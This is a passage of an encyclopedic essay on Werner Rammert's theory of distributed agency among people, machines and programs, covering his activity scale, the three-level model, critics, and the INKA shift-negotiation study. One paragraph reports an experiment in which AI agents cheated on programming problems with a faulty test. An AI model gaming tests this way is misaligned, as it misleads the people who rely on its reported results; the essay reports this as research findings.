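# Werner Rammert's theory of distributed agency between humans, machines and programs

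## Why Rammert asked whether machines act

Distributed agency is a theory in the sociology of technology about how people and advanced technology act together. Werner Rammert, a German sociologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has developed it in a series of texts since the late 1990s. He holds that when automatic machinery and software help to fly an aircraft, for example, people, machines and programs perform the action together and contribute to different degrees. "Agency" means the capacity to contribute to an action. "Advanced technology" means systems that sense, compute, adapt and communicate, unlike simple tools and fixed machines.

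Classical sociological theories of action reserve action for people and treat technology as a neutral means to their ends. In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer summarize this view as the claim that humans act and machines merely function. Rammert set out to replace this dualism. The two sociologists wrote the essay for a volume they edited, *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can machines act?"). The question was timely because engineers had begun to talk of programs that cooperate and robots that plan, while sociologists still kept the word "action" for conscious beings who intend what they do. Rammert thinks this gap arose mostly because the sociologists' concept had become too narrow, rather than because the engineers were speaking loosely.

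### Kant's will and Reuleaux's machine

Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"), traces the division between the two realms from Aristotle's separation of making from doing to Jürgen Habermas's separation of work from interaction. The division is sharpest between Immanuel Kant's definition of autonomy and Franz Reuleaux's definition of a machine. Kant defined autonomy as freedom from external compulsion together with the will's capacity to follow only those moral laws it has given itself. Reuleaux, an engineer who published a theory of machines in 1875, defined the essence of a machine as forced movement, meaning that its parts fit together so that each can move along only one path, like the wheels of a clock driven by its spring.

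By these definitions, an "autonomous machine" is a contradiction in terms. Rammert avoids this contradiction by treating Kant's free will and Reuleaux's forced movement as the two ends of a scale and looking at what lies between them. Nobody acts completely independently, since every action builds on earlier actions and the actions of others. Machines differ in how far they start and steer their own movements.

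A Kantian can object that autonomy in Kant's sense is a moral standing that one either has or lacks, so Rammert is discussing something else. Rammert (2008) more or less grants this in *Where the action is*. He allows that the dichotomy may help to keep morality apart from causality, and denies only that it helps anyone study how technology is changing. Some of his phrasing suggests a stronger claim.

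### Two illusions

In 2003 Rammert argued that the dualism rests on two illusions, one for each half of the sentence about humans and machines.

Rammert argues that people deceive themselves about their own autonomy, relying mostly on other people's work. Feuerbach's criticism of religion, Darwin's theory of descent, Marx's criticism of society and Freud's discovery of the unconscious each weakened the idea that people freely determine their actions, and brain research has weakened it further. Sociologists should accept this readily, because they study the institutions that constrain individuals. Yet they still analyse intentions and shared meanings as if people could form them without any objects around them. Rammert suspects they fear that including objects in the analysis might mean losing what remains of human freedom to determinism.

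A list of great names is weak support for an argument, and Kant knew that natural forces act on people too. Rammert's example from air traffic is stronger evidence. Controllers and captains who work inside a large mixed system do not always show the autonomy and responsibility they are capable of. If human conduct varies that much, knowing that a human did something is not enough to establish how much agency was involved, and the theory needs only this point.

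The dualist's other illusion is that technical objects are perfectly determined. Rammert notes that in books on machines from the seventeenth century onwards, the operators gradually disappeared from the drawings, and later so did the hands and eyes at the controls. Thinkers likewise removed people from the concept of technology, until it meant whatever is unconscious, repetitive and calculable, the opposite of the human and the social. After the mechanisation of work, two world wars and the arrival of nuclear plants, critics of technology fell into the same pattern from the other side, describing technology as fate and crediting it with all the autonomy that others had denied it.

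"Illusion" is a strong word for the belief that machines are determined. Rammert says that programs remain algorithms, and that a robot with many stored courses of action is still a programmed combination of determined systems. But the robot is less predictable than earlier machines. An onlooker can see where a mobile crane is heading, but not where a mobile robot will move next. Rammert's point therefore leaves determinism about the parts intact. It holds for the people who have to deal with the whole system, because they cannot treat it as a device with one fixed course.

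### Why two generations of theory did not satisfy him

Social research on technology had by then gone through two phases, and Rammert found the dualism in both. The first generation of researchers studied whether technology brings relief or alienation, opportunities or risks. They treated technology as something fixed that affects society from outside, so they took an automated system as given and discussed only its consequences. This approach concedes too much autonomy to machines from the start, and it encourages talk of technical progress as an uncontrollable force with its own momentum.

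The second generation reversed the question and asked how society shapes technology. Its members studied how economic structures, political power and cultural patterns steer a device's development, and regarded the device as a flexible construction. Rammert counts his own earlier books among this work, so his criticism of it is partly self-criticism. He argues that researchers focused so much on how people construct an artefact that they lost sight of what it then contributes and the resistance it offers. They attributed all autonomy to people or society. In practice, this led to exaggerated trust in control through standards of technical perfection, ethical limits or political decisions.

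### Two arguments for a theory without the split

Rammert gives two reasons for starting again. He calls one of them ontological, because it concerns what exists. He claims that technical objects have changed, both in their capacity for action and in how closely they interact with people. To say how far they have changed, sociologists must compare higher and lower degrees of that capacity, and for this they need a common framework for people and things. The dualism gives them a separate framework for each, with no way to relate the two.

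The factual premise is sound. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point to industrial robots, whose arms at first ran through fixed programs. The next generation selected the right stored program as the situation changed, and by 2002 service robots were finding their way through busy rooms, avoiding obstacles and looking for a charging station when their batteries ran low. The step to a common framework is less well supported. One can compare the speed of a bank clerk and a cash machine without assuming that both act. The dispute is over whether agency is a single thing that each has more or less of, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer rely on the three-level model of agency to settle it.

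The epistemological argument concerns how researchers look at the world. Rammert concedes that the separate perspectives have each proved useful, one for understanding society and the other for building technology. But the boundaries between technology and society and between the natural and the artificial are blurring, and researchers increasingly want to understand the mixtures. If they take such boundaries for granted, they cannot examine how people draw them or what crosses them, so they need a framework that lets them study the boundaries themselves. Rammert presents this as a change of perspective, separate from any change in the objects. However, this second argument also relies on a blurring in the world, so the two arguments are less independent than he suggests.

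Rammert says expressly that neither argument implies that technical agents now act as human beings do. He claims that social actions come about through activities spread over human and nonhuman units. Whether a clerk or a cash machine pays out the money, the operation is part of a social action. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer concede that technologies do not act as people act, do not interact as people meet one another, and are not intelligent or reflexive in the sense in which people are. In an earlier essay, *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference* (1999), Rammert writes that both humans and nonhumans can have agency, but only humans can experience their relation to technology and reflect on it. He calls it banal to point out that an autopilot bears no legal responsibility for the course of the aircraft, meaning that this is true but leaves open everything a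 sociologist would want to find out.

### Agents, pragmatism and actor-network theory

The technology that most impressed Rammert was the software agent. The name comes from business, where an agent works on someone else's behalf and chooses the steps. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe a program that receives a task, goes onto the internet, finds suitable databases, books the cheapest journey and pays the bill. The user sets the task but does not dictate the steps. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had given the standard description in 1995, with four features:

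- autonomy: the program works without someone directing each step;
- reactivity: it registers changes in its environment and responds to them;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal;
- sociability: it deals with other agents.

A multi-agent system consists of several such programs that divide a task and coordinate their work. In the older design, one program controlled the rest. In the systems Rammert has in mind, one agent takes the order from the user, another passes it on, brokers offer it around, and groups of service agents carry it out. Agents can swap roles, and an agent that has stored bad experiences with another may stop cooperating with it. Designers copied these arrangements from markets, auctions and scientific communities, so it is unsurprising that a sociologist's vocabulary fits them. This fit is weaker evidence about technology in general than it would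 be if the engineers had arrived at the same patterns without copying human society.

These systems also changed the debate about artificial intelligence. The classic debate, prompted by chess programs and general problem-solvers, was about whether computers can think. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer regard it as a dispute between two faiths, one in the uniqueness of the human mind and the other in its reduction to physical processes. Programs that cooperate instead raise the question of whether machines can act. To address it, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a blind test in which people judge whether they are dealing with a machine. Turing replaced the question of what thought essentially is with the question of when people in fact ascribe intelligence to something, which observers could answer.

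This preference comes from pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, John Dewey and George Herbert Mead. A pragmatist judges a concept by what follows from using it. Rammert takes from Dewey the idea that technology does not exist outside its use, so it should be studied in practice, and from Mead the idea that the meaning of an act emerges in the exchange with others. By the pragmatist criterion, the dualism matters because it leads people to ask whether man or machine has the upper hand. Rammert wants designers and sociologists to ask together how best to distribute activities among people, machines and programs for a given purpose, and how much autonomy to give each.

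Rammert's approach had a rival in actor-network theory, developed by the French sociologists of science Bruno Latour and Michel Callon. Their theory describes humans and nonhumans in the same terms. Its basic unit is the "actant", a term from the study of signs for anything that can be the subject of a sentence about doing something. A doorman and a door-closer are both actants. Researchers trace how actants become tied into networks. Rammert also refuses to separate people from things in advance, but he insists on differences of degree that this vocabulary obscures.

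### The texts

The theory grew over more than two decades, and its terms shifted a little on the way.

- 2002: in *Technik und Handeln*, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer introduced the gradual concept of agency, with its levels of causality, contingency and intentionality. The same year Rammert, in *Technik als verteilte Aktion* ("Technology as Distributed Action"), sketched how activities spread over mixed constellations.
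- 2003: in *Technik in Aktion*, Rammert turned the doubts about both halves of the dualism into the charge of two illusions, and contrasted distributed activity with hierarchical division of labour.
- 2008: in *Where the action is*, Rammert restated the theory in English, gave separate names to the relations between people, between technical agents, and between people and objects, and introduced the term "framed interactivity" for loose coordination within a set frame.
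- 2012: a chapter in the volume *Agency without Actors?*, entitled "Distributed Agency and Advanced Technology", took up how to analyse constellations of "collective inter-agency".
- 2025: Rammert, in *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, published on 28 August, brought the work together in an English version of the German book *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* ("Technology – Action – Knowledge").

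The 2025 book has 312 pages in three parts, on technology and social structure, on concepts, and on cases. The cases include air traffic control, self-driving cars, video surveillance and multi-agent systems. Its publisher, Springer, describes Rammert's programme as "post-ANT", meaning that it comes after actor-network theory and goes beyond it. Springer also says the book presents an updated theory that joins two ideas: technology is a process by which people make sequences of events reliable, and constellations of human, physical and symbolic media carry those sequences. Both ideas were already in the 1999 essay. The book seems to consolidate the theory more than it revises the claims of 2002 and 2003, and it now names artificial intelligence as the theory's main field of application.

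A year earlier, Rammert (2024) had introduced a newer line of thought in *Doing Things with Words and Things*. He compares technical acts with speech acts, which are utterances, such as promises, that do something by being spoken, and treats both as ways in which people make meaning. Rammert had used Kant to represent the dualism in 2003, but here he names him alongside Dewey and Mead as a source of the pragmatist approach.

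## Degrees of agency in people, machines and programs

Rammert grades agency in two separate ways. A five-step activity scale ranks technical objects by how much they do on their own. The three-level model he built with Schulz-Schaeffer applies to any unit, including a bank clerk or a hammer. An engineer can move a brake up the activity scale without deciding whether brakes act, because the three-level model covers that question.

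### The activity scale

Rammert built the scale in 2003 by listing the ways a device can become more active: how it moves, does its work, senses its surroundings and controls itself. In 2008 he added how it communicates with other devices and changed the steps of the scale. He ranks a system by its overall performance, whatever its purpose.

| Step | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive: a tool that people move in every respect | Passive: an instrument that moves only from outside, such as a hammer |
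| 2 | Active: a machine that performs some operations itself | Semi-active: an apparatus with one self-acting aspect, such as a record player |
| 3 | Reactive: a mechanism that makes simple adjustments to its surroundings | Re-active: a system with feedback loops, such as adaptive heating |
| 4 | Interactive: units that coordinate by adjusting to one another, such as a multi-agent system | Pro-active: a system whose programs activate themselves, such as stability control in a car |
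| 5 | Transactive: a unit that reflects on its own ends and means and changes them | Co-operative: distributed units that coordinate themselves, such as mobile robots |

The versions match up to the third step. After that, the "interactive" systems of 2003 more or less become the "co-operative" ones of 2008, a pro-active step is added below them, and the transactive step is dropped. The transactive step fit oddly in a scale for technology, since Rammert wrote that only human teams had reached it "so far". But without it, the scale has no step at which a unit reconsiders its goals.

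That "so far" dates from 2003. By 2026, AI agents write and test software, and change their approach when a test fails. They thus revise their means, but their ends still come from the people who set the task.

In 2008 Rammert took a single device, the brake, through all five steps:

- Passive: the brake works mechanically, as a simple tool.
- Semi-active: a small motor activates it, which makes it a hydraulic machine.
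- Re-active: a measuring instrument feeds readings back to it.
- Pro-active: the brakes of high-speed trains such as the German ICE and the French TGV monitor conditions inside and outside the system, compute the critical values and start braking themselves.
- Co-operative: the brake systems at the different wheels also communicate with one another.

A brake's place on the scale therefore depends on its exact equipment and on how its parts connect. The scale also has a weakness, because its steps do not have to build on one another. If an engineer linked the wheels of a re-active brake, its parts would communicate even though it never started braking on its own initiative. Such a brake has no obvious place on the scale.

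According to Rammert, the vocabulary of agency brings no new insight on the lowest two steps, and perhaps on the third, where the mechanical vocabulary of operations and determined movements is sufficient. Talk of agency makes sense only when the parts can behave in more than one fixed way, interaction with other parts or with the surroundings changes what they do, and some parts look for new information to select their behaviour or even to change the frame they work in.

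In 2003 Rammert used drills to show why he thought agency became the better description only at the interactive level. A hand drill is passive, a power drill is active, and a drill that senses harder concrete and switches itself to hammer action is reactive. An interactive system finds its own way through rock for a tunnel, within a corridor that engineers have programmed in advance. He gave no example of a transactive drill.

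The rule protects the theory from an easy objection. Nobody learns anything from hearing that a hammer is an agent, and Rammert agrees.

### Three levels for any unit

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use a three-level model to grade the kind of contribution a unit makes. Each level adds a criterion to the one below it, and they also allow for differences of degree within each level.

- Causality: the unit makes a difference to a state or a course of events. At the low end it causes a brief disturbance, and at the high end it permanently restructures what others do.
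- Contingency: the unit could have behaved otherwise. At the low end it selects from a few given options, as a clerk does under strict regulations or a program with fixed if-then rules. At the high end it generates new options, as a learning program may.
- Intentionality: someone uses terms such as "belief", "goal" and "commitment" to steer or interpret the unit's behaviour. At the low end observers ascribe simple dispositions to the unit. At the high end the unit steers and coordinates its own behaviour with a complex vocabulary of this kind.

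The levels are based on three features of action named by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. Actors make a difference to what would otherwise have happened, they could have acted differently at any point, and they can usually explain their conduct if asked. Giddens treated these as aspects of one concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into levels, and acknowledge that this goes against Giddens's intention. They argue that Giddens, who denied that action must always have an intentional side, ran into difficulties on this question, and that the difficulties go away if not every feature has to matter in every situation.

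Giddens's third feature is the actor's ability to explain their own conduct. The model replaces this with the use of a vocabulary, either by the unit or by somebody observing it. Much of the later dispute is about this substitution.

### The clerk and the cash machine

A bank clerk and a cash machine are equal at the level of causality because both count the money and hand it over. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer note that customers mostly cannot tell which parts of a payment staff handle and which the bank's computers handle, and do not care as long as the money arrives.

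A bank clerk and a cash machine differ when the customer suddenly asks for a smaller sum, all in small notes. In the 2002 version of Rammert's example, the clerk can meet the new request but the machine continues its program, so only the clerk reaches the level of contingency. By 2008 Rammert was describing more capable machines that check the customer's identity and credit limit, vary the number of notes, signal misuse and stop the transaction. These machines choose among options that programmers supplied, which puts them at the low end of contingency. A clerk who hands over five 100-euro notes out of habit may be using none of a clerk's freedom, so the machine may be more flexible than the clerk in that transaction.

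People and machines differ again at the level of intentionality. A clerk who refuses a payment can give a reason. When a machine refuses one, a customer may say that it "thinks" the card is stolen. This ascribes only a simple disposition to the machine, and a description of its security check would explain the refusal equally well.

The example also shows how Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer choose a level of agency. They argue that where people judge human conduct only by its effect, researchers should not hold technology to a higher standard. This is reasonable for handing over money, but it leaves the choice of level to the researcher. That choice depends heavily on whether the researcher looks at an ordinary withdrawal or a disputed one.

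To support the unflattering view of the clerk, Rammert writes that if one counted people's activities, only five percent would qualify as actions with reflected intentions. The rest would follow practical reasons that people could mostly explain if asked, or routines that often lack even those. His only reference is to *Was sich liebt, das nervt sich* (roughly, "Those who love each other get on each other's nerves"), a 2008 book by the French sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann. He cites it without a page number, after the sentence about routines. Rammert describes no count and does not explain how anyone would divide a day into countable activities. The figure is best read as a way of saying "very few". The model does not depend on it, since it needs only the uncontroversial point that people often act without reflecting.

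### Latour and the missing distinctions

In actor-network theory, Latour advises researchers to work out what a thing does by imagining what others would have to do without it. Without a door-closer, for example, someone would have to keep shutting the door. By this test, a speed bump acts because it makes drivers slow down, and the heavy weight on a hotel key acts because it reminds guests to hand the key in.

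Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept all this at the level of causality, but they object that Latour's vocabulary cannot distinguish causing a change from being able to do otherwise. A speed bump and a program that selects its next step both count only as actants. The sentence "the jet engines fly the plane" is grammatical, but they say it makes no sense as a description of a separate activity, because the engines would not do this alone. All grammatical subjects have the same standing, so the sentence form hides differences that an observer could record.

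In 2008 Rammert added that the actant vocabulary leads to "a certain blindness towards observable actions and interactions" and to underrating how people make sense of events. This matters more to him than to Latour because he is a pragmatist, and pragmatists hold that the meaning of an act emerges only from the responses to it.

Latour's defenders can answer that he and Callon adopted a common vocabulary to avoid prejudging who or what acts, and that researchers who use it can still note that the door-closer did the same thing every time. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer acknowledge the intention behind the vocabulary but suspect that in some of the case studies it predetermined the finding that things act. Even if the suspicion is unfair, the levels in their model have the practical advantage of giving different researchers the same terms for comparing cases, whereas a researcher who uses actants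 has to describe each difference afresh.

### Collins and Kusch, and Grunwald

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch deny that machines act. They define action as intended behaviour and hold that machines have no intentions, so machines merely behave.

Harry Collins and Martin Kusch explain why some machines seem to act by describing a class of human actions they call "mimeomorphic", which people try to perform with the same behaviour each time, such as fitting a wheel to a car on a production line. A machine can copy the behaviour so well that an onlooker sees no difference. The worker is still acting, because they could fit the wheel in another way and deliberately do not.

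Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that the premises already assume this conclusion. If we assume that machines can only behave, no investigation of machines will find one that acts. They also think the choice between repetitive behaviour and fully meaningful action leaves out the intermediate stages that interest them.

The reply works against the definition, which has survived because no machine could refute it. But Collins and Kusch also claimed that machines can successfully imitate only those human actions that already have this repetitive form. Evidence can test this second claim, and it now looks wrong. People do not behave identically each time they translate an article or write a computer program, yet chatbots now do both.

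Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, does not quite reserve action for humans. Grunwald (2009), in *Zum Handlungsbegriff in Technikphilosophie und Technikethik* ("On the Concept of Action in the Philosophy and Ethics of Technology"), defines an action as something that we can attribute to an actor, that the actor can perform or omit, and that can succeed or fail. He remarks that when a lorry drives past, we say that the driver acts, not the lorry. But he adds that calling something an action always requires interpretation. Two coughs may sound alike, although one is involuntary and the other is a warning to a business partner about to make a mistake in a negotiation.

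Grunwald sees no immediate reason to reject the word "planning" for robots. A robot compares its situation with a target state, assembles possible plans from the information it has and selects one by given criteria. Grunwald accepts talk of technical agency in the sense of such a feedback loop. But he gives two reasons why using the same word for both does not show that robots and people plan in the same way.

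Robots adapt by trial and error, whereas people who plan a house or a flight to the moon decide what they want and think the whole course through beforehand. Designers also set a robot's goals, parts of its knowledge and the limits of its behaviour, and robots cannot "so far" revise the arrangements that keep them within those limits. People therefore assign responsibility to makers and operators.

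Rammert could accept most of this, since he also denies that machines act as people do. The point about trial and error is weaker now that AI agents can plan before they act. The point about who sets the goals is harder for him to answer, because neither contingency nor intentionality covers whether a unit chose its own goal. Contingency measures the range of a unit's options, and intentionality concerns the vocabulary in which someone steers or describes its behaviour. Rammert dropped the transactive step of 2003, which came close to covering this choice.

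### Property or way of speaking

The level of intentionality raises a problem of its own. It may measure something about the unit, or only how observers talk about it.

The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1979 that one can consistently say a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold. Yoav Shoham, who worked on software agents, replied that this gains us nothing, because we understand thermostats well enough without it. Describing complicated systems this way saves effort, since a full mechanical description would be too long to use.

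Programmers then built software agents out of such terms. In a "belief, desire, intention" design, the agent keeps a goal until it reaches it or finds it unreachable, and keeps a commitment until it fulfils it or its partner releases the agent from it. The terms determine how the program works. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer write that such agents really are capable of intentional action, at least in the sense that they steer and communicate their behaviour in these terms.

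The low end of this level therefore depends on what an observer says about a thermostat, and the high end on how a program is built. A unit does not move from one end to the other by gaining more of a single quality, so "degree" is a doubtful word here.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, answering as pragmatists, argue that the same question arises about people. We cannot see other people's intentions, so we infer them from outward signs. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that motives are terms in which people interpret conduct, not fixed elements inside a person.

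Societies have also changed their views on who can act. From the late Middle Ages, the law extended legal capacity beyond human beings to associations and companies. By 2002, English and American criminal law treated companies as capable of guilt, while most German legal scholars still rejected the idea. On this view, an ascription of agency looks like a property once everyone takes it for granted, so sociologists should study which machines people treat as agents, in which settings, and with what results.

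They do not conclude that anyone can redefine action at will. Even scholars who know that individual authorship is a modern invention still want credit for their papers.

The argument shows that agency is ascribed to people as well as to machines, but not that human agency is only a matter of ascription. One can accept that courts decide who counts as having acted with intent and still think that the defendant either meant to do it or did not. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer set that question aside, as sociologists are entitled to do. As a result, a machine's high score for intentionality may reflect how a society views the machine more than the machine's own properties.

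Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) later separated two sources of ascription in *Deutung und Delegation* ("Interpretation and Delegation"). The paper begins with people who shout at their computers. In one online survey, nearly two thirds of respondents admitted to having shouted at or insulted theirs, and most of them were experienced users. An American bar owner shot his laptop four times and hung it on the wall like a hunting trophy. Such people apply a pattern from their dealings with other people, usually without noticing, and normally drop it when they do notice. Their behaviour is worth studying, but it is not evidence of what computers can do.

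A police officer who directs traffic at a junction performs meaningful actions, and drivers respond to them. When people delegate this task to a traffic light, its signals have the same meaning for drivers and serve the same purpose. Schulz-Schaeffer concludes that the light takes over the whole meaningful action, whereas Collins and Kusch hold that it takes over only the arm movements. The meaning comes from the people who designed and use the light, but part of it passes into the device, which is why a traffic light can malfunction, unlike a river. Schulz-Schaeffer limits his claim to directing traffic, since the light does not take over the officer's power to punish.

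Schulz-Schaeffer's traffic light example is hard to reconcile with Rammert's activity scale. An ordinary traffic light runs through a fixed cycle, so by Rammert's rule mechanical terms should be enough to describe it. Schulz-Schaeffer says it takes part in the action because of its place in a chain of human conduct, whereas Rammert grades devices by performance and expressly disregards their function. A simple device in an important position will therefore rank low by Rammert's standard and high by Schulz-Schaeffer's, and Rammert's theory does not settle which should prevail.

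### More levels or more dimensions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, the Stuttgart sociologist Jan-Felix Schrape (2025) draws on Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's work but distinguishes five fundamental levels of agency instead of three. He applies these levels to the interplay of artificial intelligence and social action. He also extends their point about convention historically, arguing that ideas of what counts as intelligent technology keep shifting as society changes. Anyone testing machine intelligence or agency therefore needs to state what they are measuring and by which criteria.

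Sabine Thürmel proposes a different concept of agency for human and nonhuman actors, one that is gradual and has several dimensions. It appears in *The Participatory Turn* (2015), a chapter in a collection on collective agency edited by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn.

Extra levels help to place systems that fall between two of the old levels. Separate dimensions are better for a brake whose wheels communicate but which never starts braking on its own, or for a program that invents its own methods but not its goals, since each can score high on one dimension and low on another. But several scores no longer show which of two units has more agency overall, and Rammert wanted a common framework for people and things in order to make that comparison.

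## Interactivity between people and technical agents

A score for agency describes one unit at a time, but people and programs respond to one another while they act. Rammert calls the relations between acting units "inter-agency", and in 2008 he distinguished three types:

- Interaction takes place between people, such as two nurses who agree to swap shifts.
- Intra-activity takes place between technical agents, such as programs that divide a search among themselves.
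- Interactivity takes place between people and objects, such as a driver and an electronic brake.

In 2003 Rammert used "interaction" for relations between machines, such as football robots that pass the ball to each other instead of each heading for the goal alone. He later reserved the word for people, which makes it harder to accuse him of equating machines with people.

Users rarely see intra-activity because it happens inside technical systems, and Rammert does not think sociologists always need to study it. If a system's parts show little agency and work in a fixed sequence, researchers can treat the system as a black box, considering only its inputs and outputs. If the parts show more agency and are loosely connected, as in multi-agent systems, he advises researchers to study how the parts affect one another. Otherwise they cannot explain what people encounter when they use the system.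 However, researchers must already know something about the inside of a system to decide whether to study its parts.

Vaid's (2026) experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* did not test Rammert's theory, but they show how examining a system's inner workings can correct a first impression. On programming problems with a faulty test, 7% of AI agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to the influence of teammates, as one might first assume, since the file listing their work was still empty.

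### Meaning in three moves

Rammert bases his account of these relations on Mead's idea that a move gets its meaning from the moves that follow it. When somebody winks, the movement may be a reflex or an invitation to flirt. Rammert argues that an observer can tell only after two more moves, and he compares three sequences:

- The other person winks back, and the first winks again and laughs. The first wink was part of a flirtation.
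- The other person winks back, and the first looks away. Rammert gives the wink the same meaning as before, but the first person does not want to flirt.
- The other person looks away in embarrassment, and the first looks away too. Rammert takes the wink for a nervous disorder, which the other person tactfully ignores.

The example shows why one movement is not enough to tell flirting from a twitch, though even three may not be enough. Someone whose attempt to flirt has just failed would also look away, so the third sequence fits a rejected advance as well as a twitch. To tell which it is, an observer needs a longer exchange or some knowledge of the two people.

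Rammert asks the same question about a blinking sign on a computer screen. It could be a fault, a cursor showing where to type, or the work of spy software. He does not work through this case, but a user could settle it in much the same way, by typing a letter and seeing where it appears.

Rammert justifies the step from people to objects with a less familiar part of Mead's work. According to Mead, children first learn to take the roles of other people, for example by playing mother or sister. They then take the role of things in the same way, and so find out that an object is heavy, bends, makes a noise or moves unexpectedly. This teaches them to distinguish between their own bodies, other objects and living things.

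If Mead is right, people relate to objects socially, but the objects do not necessarily take a role in return. A child who plays with a ball, for example, supplies the ball's part too. To establish a two-sided relation, Rammert needs objects whose responses do not come from the user.

### From the hammer to the software agent

Rammert distinguishes three relations between people and technology by how much the technical side contributes. He calls the relation to a hammer instrumental. A hammer's long shaft and heavy head determine what it does, so users can rely on it and make it part of their own action. It surprises them only if it breaks or they are incompetent.

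A programmable machine needs instructions before it does anything useful. People once supplied them on punched cards and paper strips, and since the 1940s they have increasingly used software. Rammert notes that operators shut down a programmable plant by entering a command rather than simply switching it off. He calls this relation between operator and machine instructive-communicative.

In the interactive-communicative relation, the program clarifies the task in a dialogue with the user and determines on its own how to carry it out. A software agent may also build a model of its user from the user's past behaviour and adapt its own behaviour to that model.

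In the third relation, which is interactive-communicative, the program must be able to depart from what the user expects; asking questions is not enough. Rammert is thus applying his criterion of contingency to conversation. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, could respond to users rather like a therapist by picking out key words from what they typed and inserting them into ready-made sentences. In 2003 Rammert classed this as an instrumental relation that merely used words, because the answers were standardised.

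Rammert was slightly more generous in 2008, when he counted questions like ELIZA's among the beginnings of the new relation but still found only marginal changes on the program's side. Today's chatbots pass the test easily, since nobody wrote their answers in advance. But Rammert does not specify whose expectations count. ELIZA may have surprised a newcomer while its programmer could predict every reply. If so, the same program would have a different relation to each.

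Rammert also thinks that the instrumental relation to advanced technology is often an illusion that designers maintain. A driver who presses a brake pedal seems to be using a simple tool, but the pedal sets off activity among several technical agents.

### Braking on an icy road

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe what happens in a car with an "intelligent" brake:

1. The driver presses the pedal, but the car's computer intercepts the command before it takes effect.
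2. Within hundredths of a second, the computer determines and compares the car's speed, its weight and the friction at all four wheels, which may be low because of ice.
3. The computer turns the driver's command into a new one, designed to prevent a skid.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer conclude that control over the action is now spread across the driver, microchips and programs. In their view, the intelligence of the driving comes from the interactivity of driver, vehicle and surroundings. They cite an article that Rammert wrote the same year, *Verteilte Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem* ("Distributed Intelligence in the Traffic System"). They also extend the idea to road traffic as a whole, in which satellites, radio signals and navigation programs contribute alongside drivers and vehicles.

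The driver shares control with the program itself, even though the engineers who wrote it decided what the brake should achieve. The engineers knew nothing about this patch of ice, and the command that reaches the wheels depends on what the computer measures there. The phrase "shared control" is still rather vague, because the contributions differ in kind. The driver decides when to brake and where to steer, and the program determines how the brakes respond.

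The brake does not fit neatly into any of the three relations. It determines automatically how to carry out a command, as in the interactive-communicative relation, but there is no dialogue with the driver, who uses the pedal like a tool.

In 2002 Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote that driverless cars were only experimental and that the future of car autopilots lay in adapting them to a human driver. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The forecast underestimated how much of the driving would be automated, but the theory does not depend on any particular division of work between people and machines.

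### Negotiating over hospital shifts

Rammert also took part in an attempt to measure interactivity. It was part of socionics, a field that combines sociology and computer science to design multi-agent systems using knowledge about how people coordinate. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007), in *Socionics*, compare it with bionics, in which engineers model technology on nature, as when Velcro was modelled on burrs. In 1998 the German Research Foundation set up a socionics programme. It chose six projects, each required to pair sociologists with computer scientists.

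One of these projects was INKA, short for "Integration of Cooperating Agents in Complex Organisations". *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings* (Meister, Schröter and colleagues, 2007) describes software agents that swap work shifts the way hospital staff do. Staff trade shifts among themselves because official rosters take too little account of when they want time off.

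The researchers gave each agent one of six social types derived from empirical studies. The "family type", for example, rarely compromises, prefers early and night shifts, and cares about money but not reputation. Human participants played the same types through a computer interface that gave them the same information as the programs and limited them to moves the programs could handle. Nobody could tell whether a negotiating partner was a person or a program.

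The researchers scored the resulting rosters on a scale from 0 to 10. They measured satisfaction by the share of leisure wishes that participants fulfilled, and frustration by the share of negotiations that ended in failure. They put both on the same scale and combined them:

overall score = 0.8 × satisfaction + 0.2 × (10 − frustration)

The mean scores depended on who was negotiating and on the mix of social types:

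| Social types in the group | Programs only | People and programs | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 |
| Several equal groups | 6.80 | 8.02 | 8.45 |
| Groups with an outsider | 6.87 | 8.19 | 8.29 |
| All six types | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 |
| All settings | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 |

Groups made up only of people did best, although Meister and colleagues had expected the mixed groups to do so because they assumed that differences between participants would be productive. The researchers noticed that people interpreted their roles flexibly, tried out tactics such as waiting for a promising offer, and learned how their partners tended to react. The programs had fixed rules for accepting an offer or breaking off, and could not learn tactics. The researchers also slowed the programs down so that their speed would not reveal that they were programs, which removed one of their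 biggest advantages.

Meister and colleagues treat these results as tendencies. Identical settings produced different scores in different runs. They ran few all-human settings, and these happened to involve social types that negotiated well.

INKA supports Rammert's view that researchers can observe interactivity directly, since the software recorded every step of every negotiation. It is weaker evidence that mixing people and programs produces anything new. Overall, the mixed groups scored between the all-human and all-program groups, as expected if each participant contributed their own negotiating skill. They beat the all-human groups only when all six types took part, and then by just 0.07 points.

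### A virtual agent and a walking aid

In *Technical Agency in Practice*, Krummheuer (2015) analysed three video recordings in detail to examine how the people in them treated a technology. Her method, conversation analysis, closely resembles Rammert's use of Mead because it finds the meaning of an utterance in how the participants respond to it.

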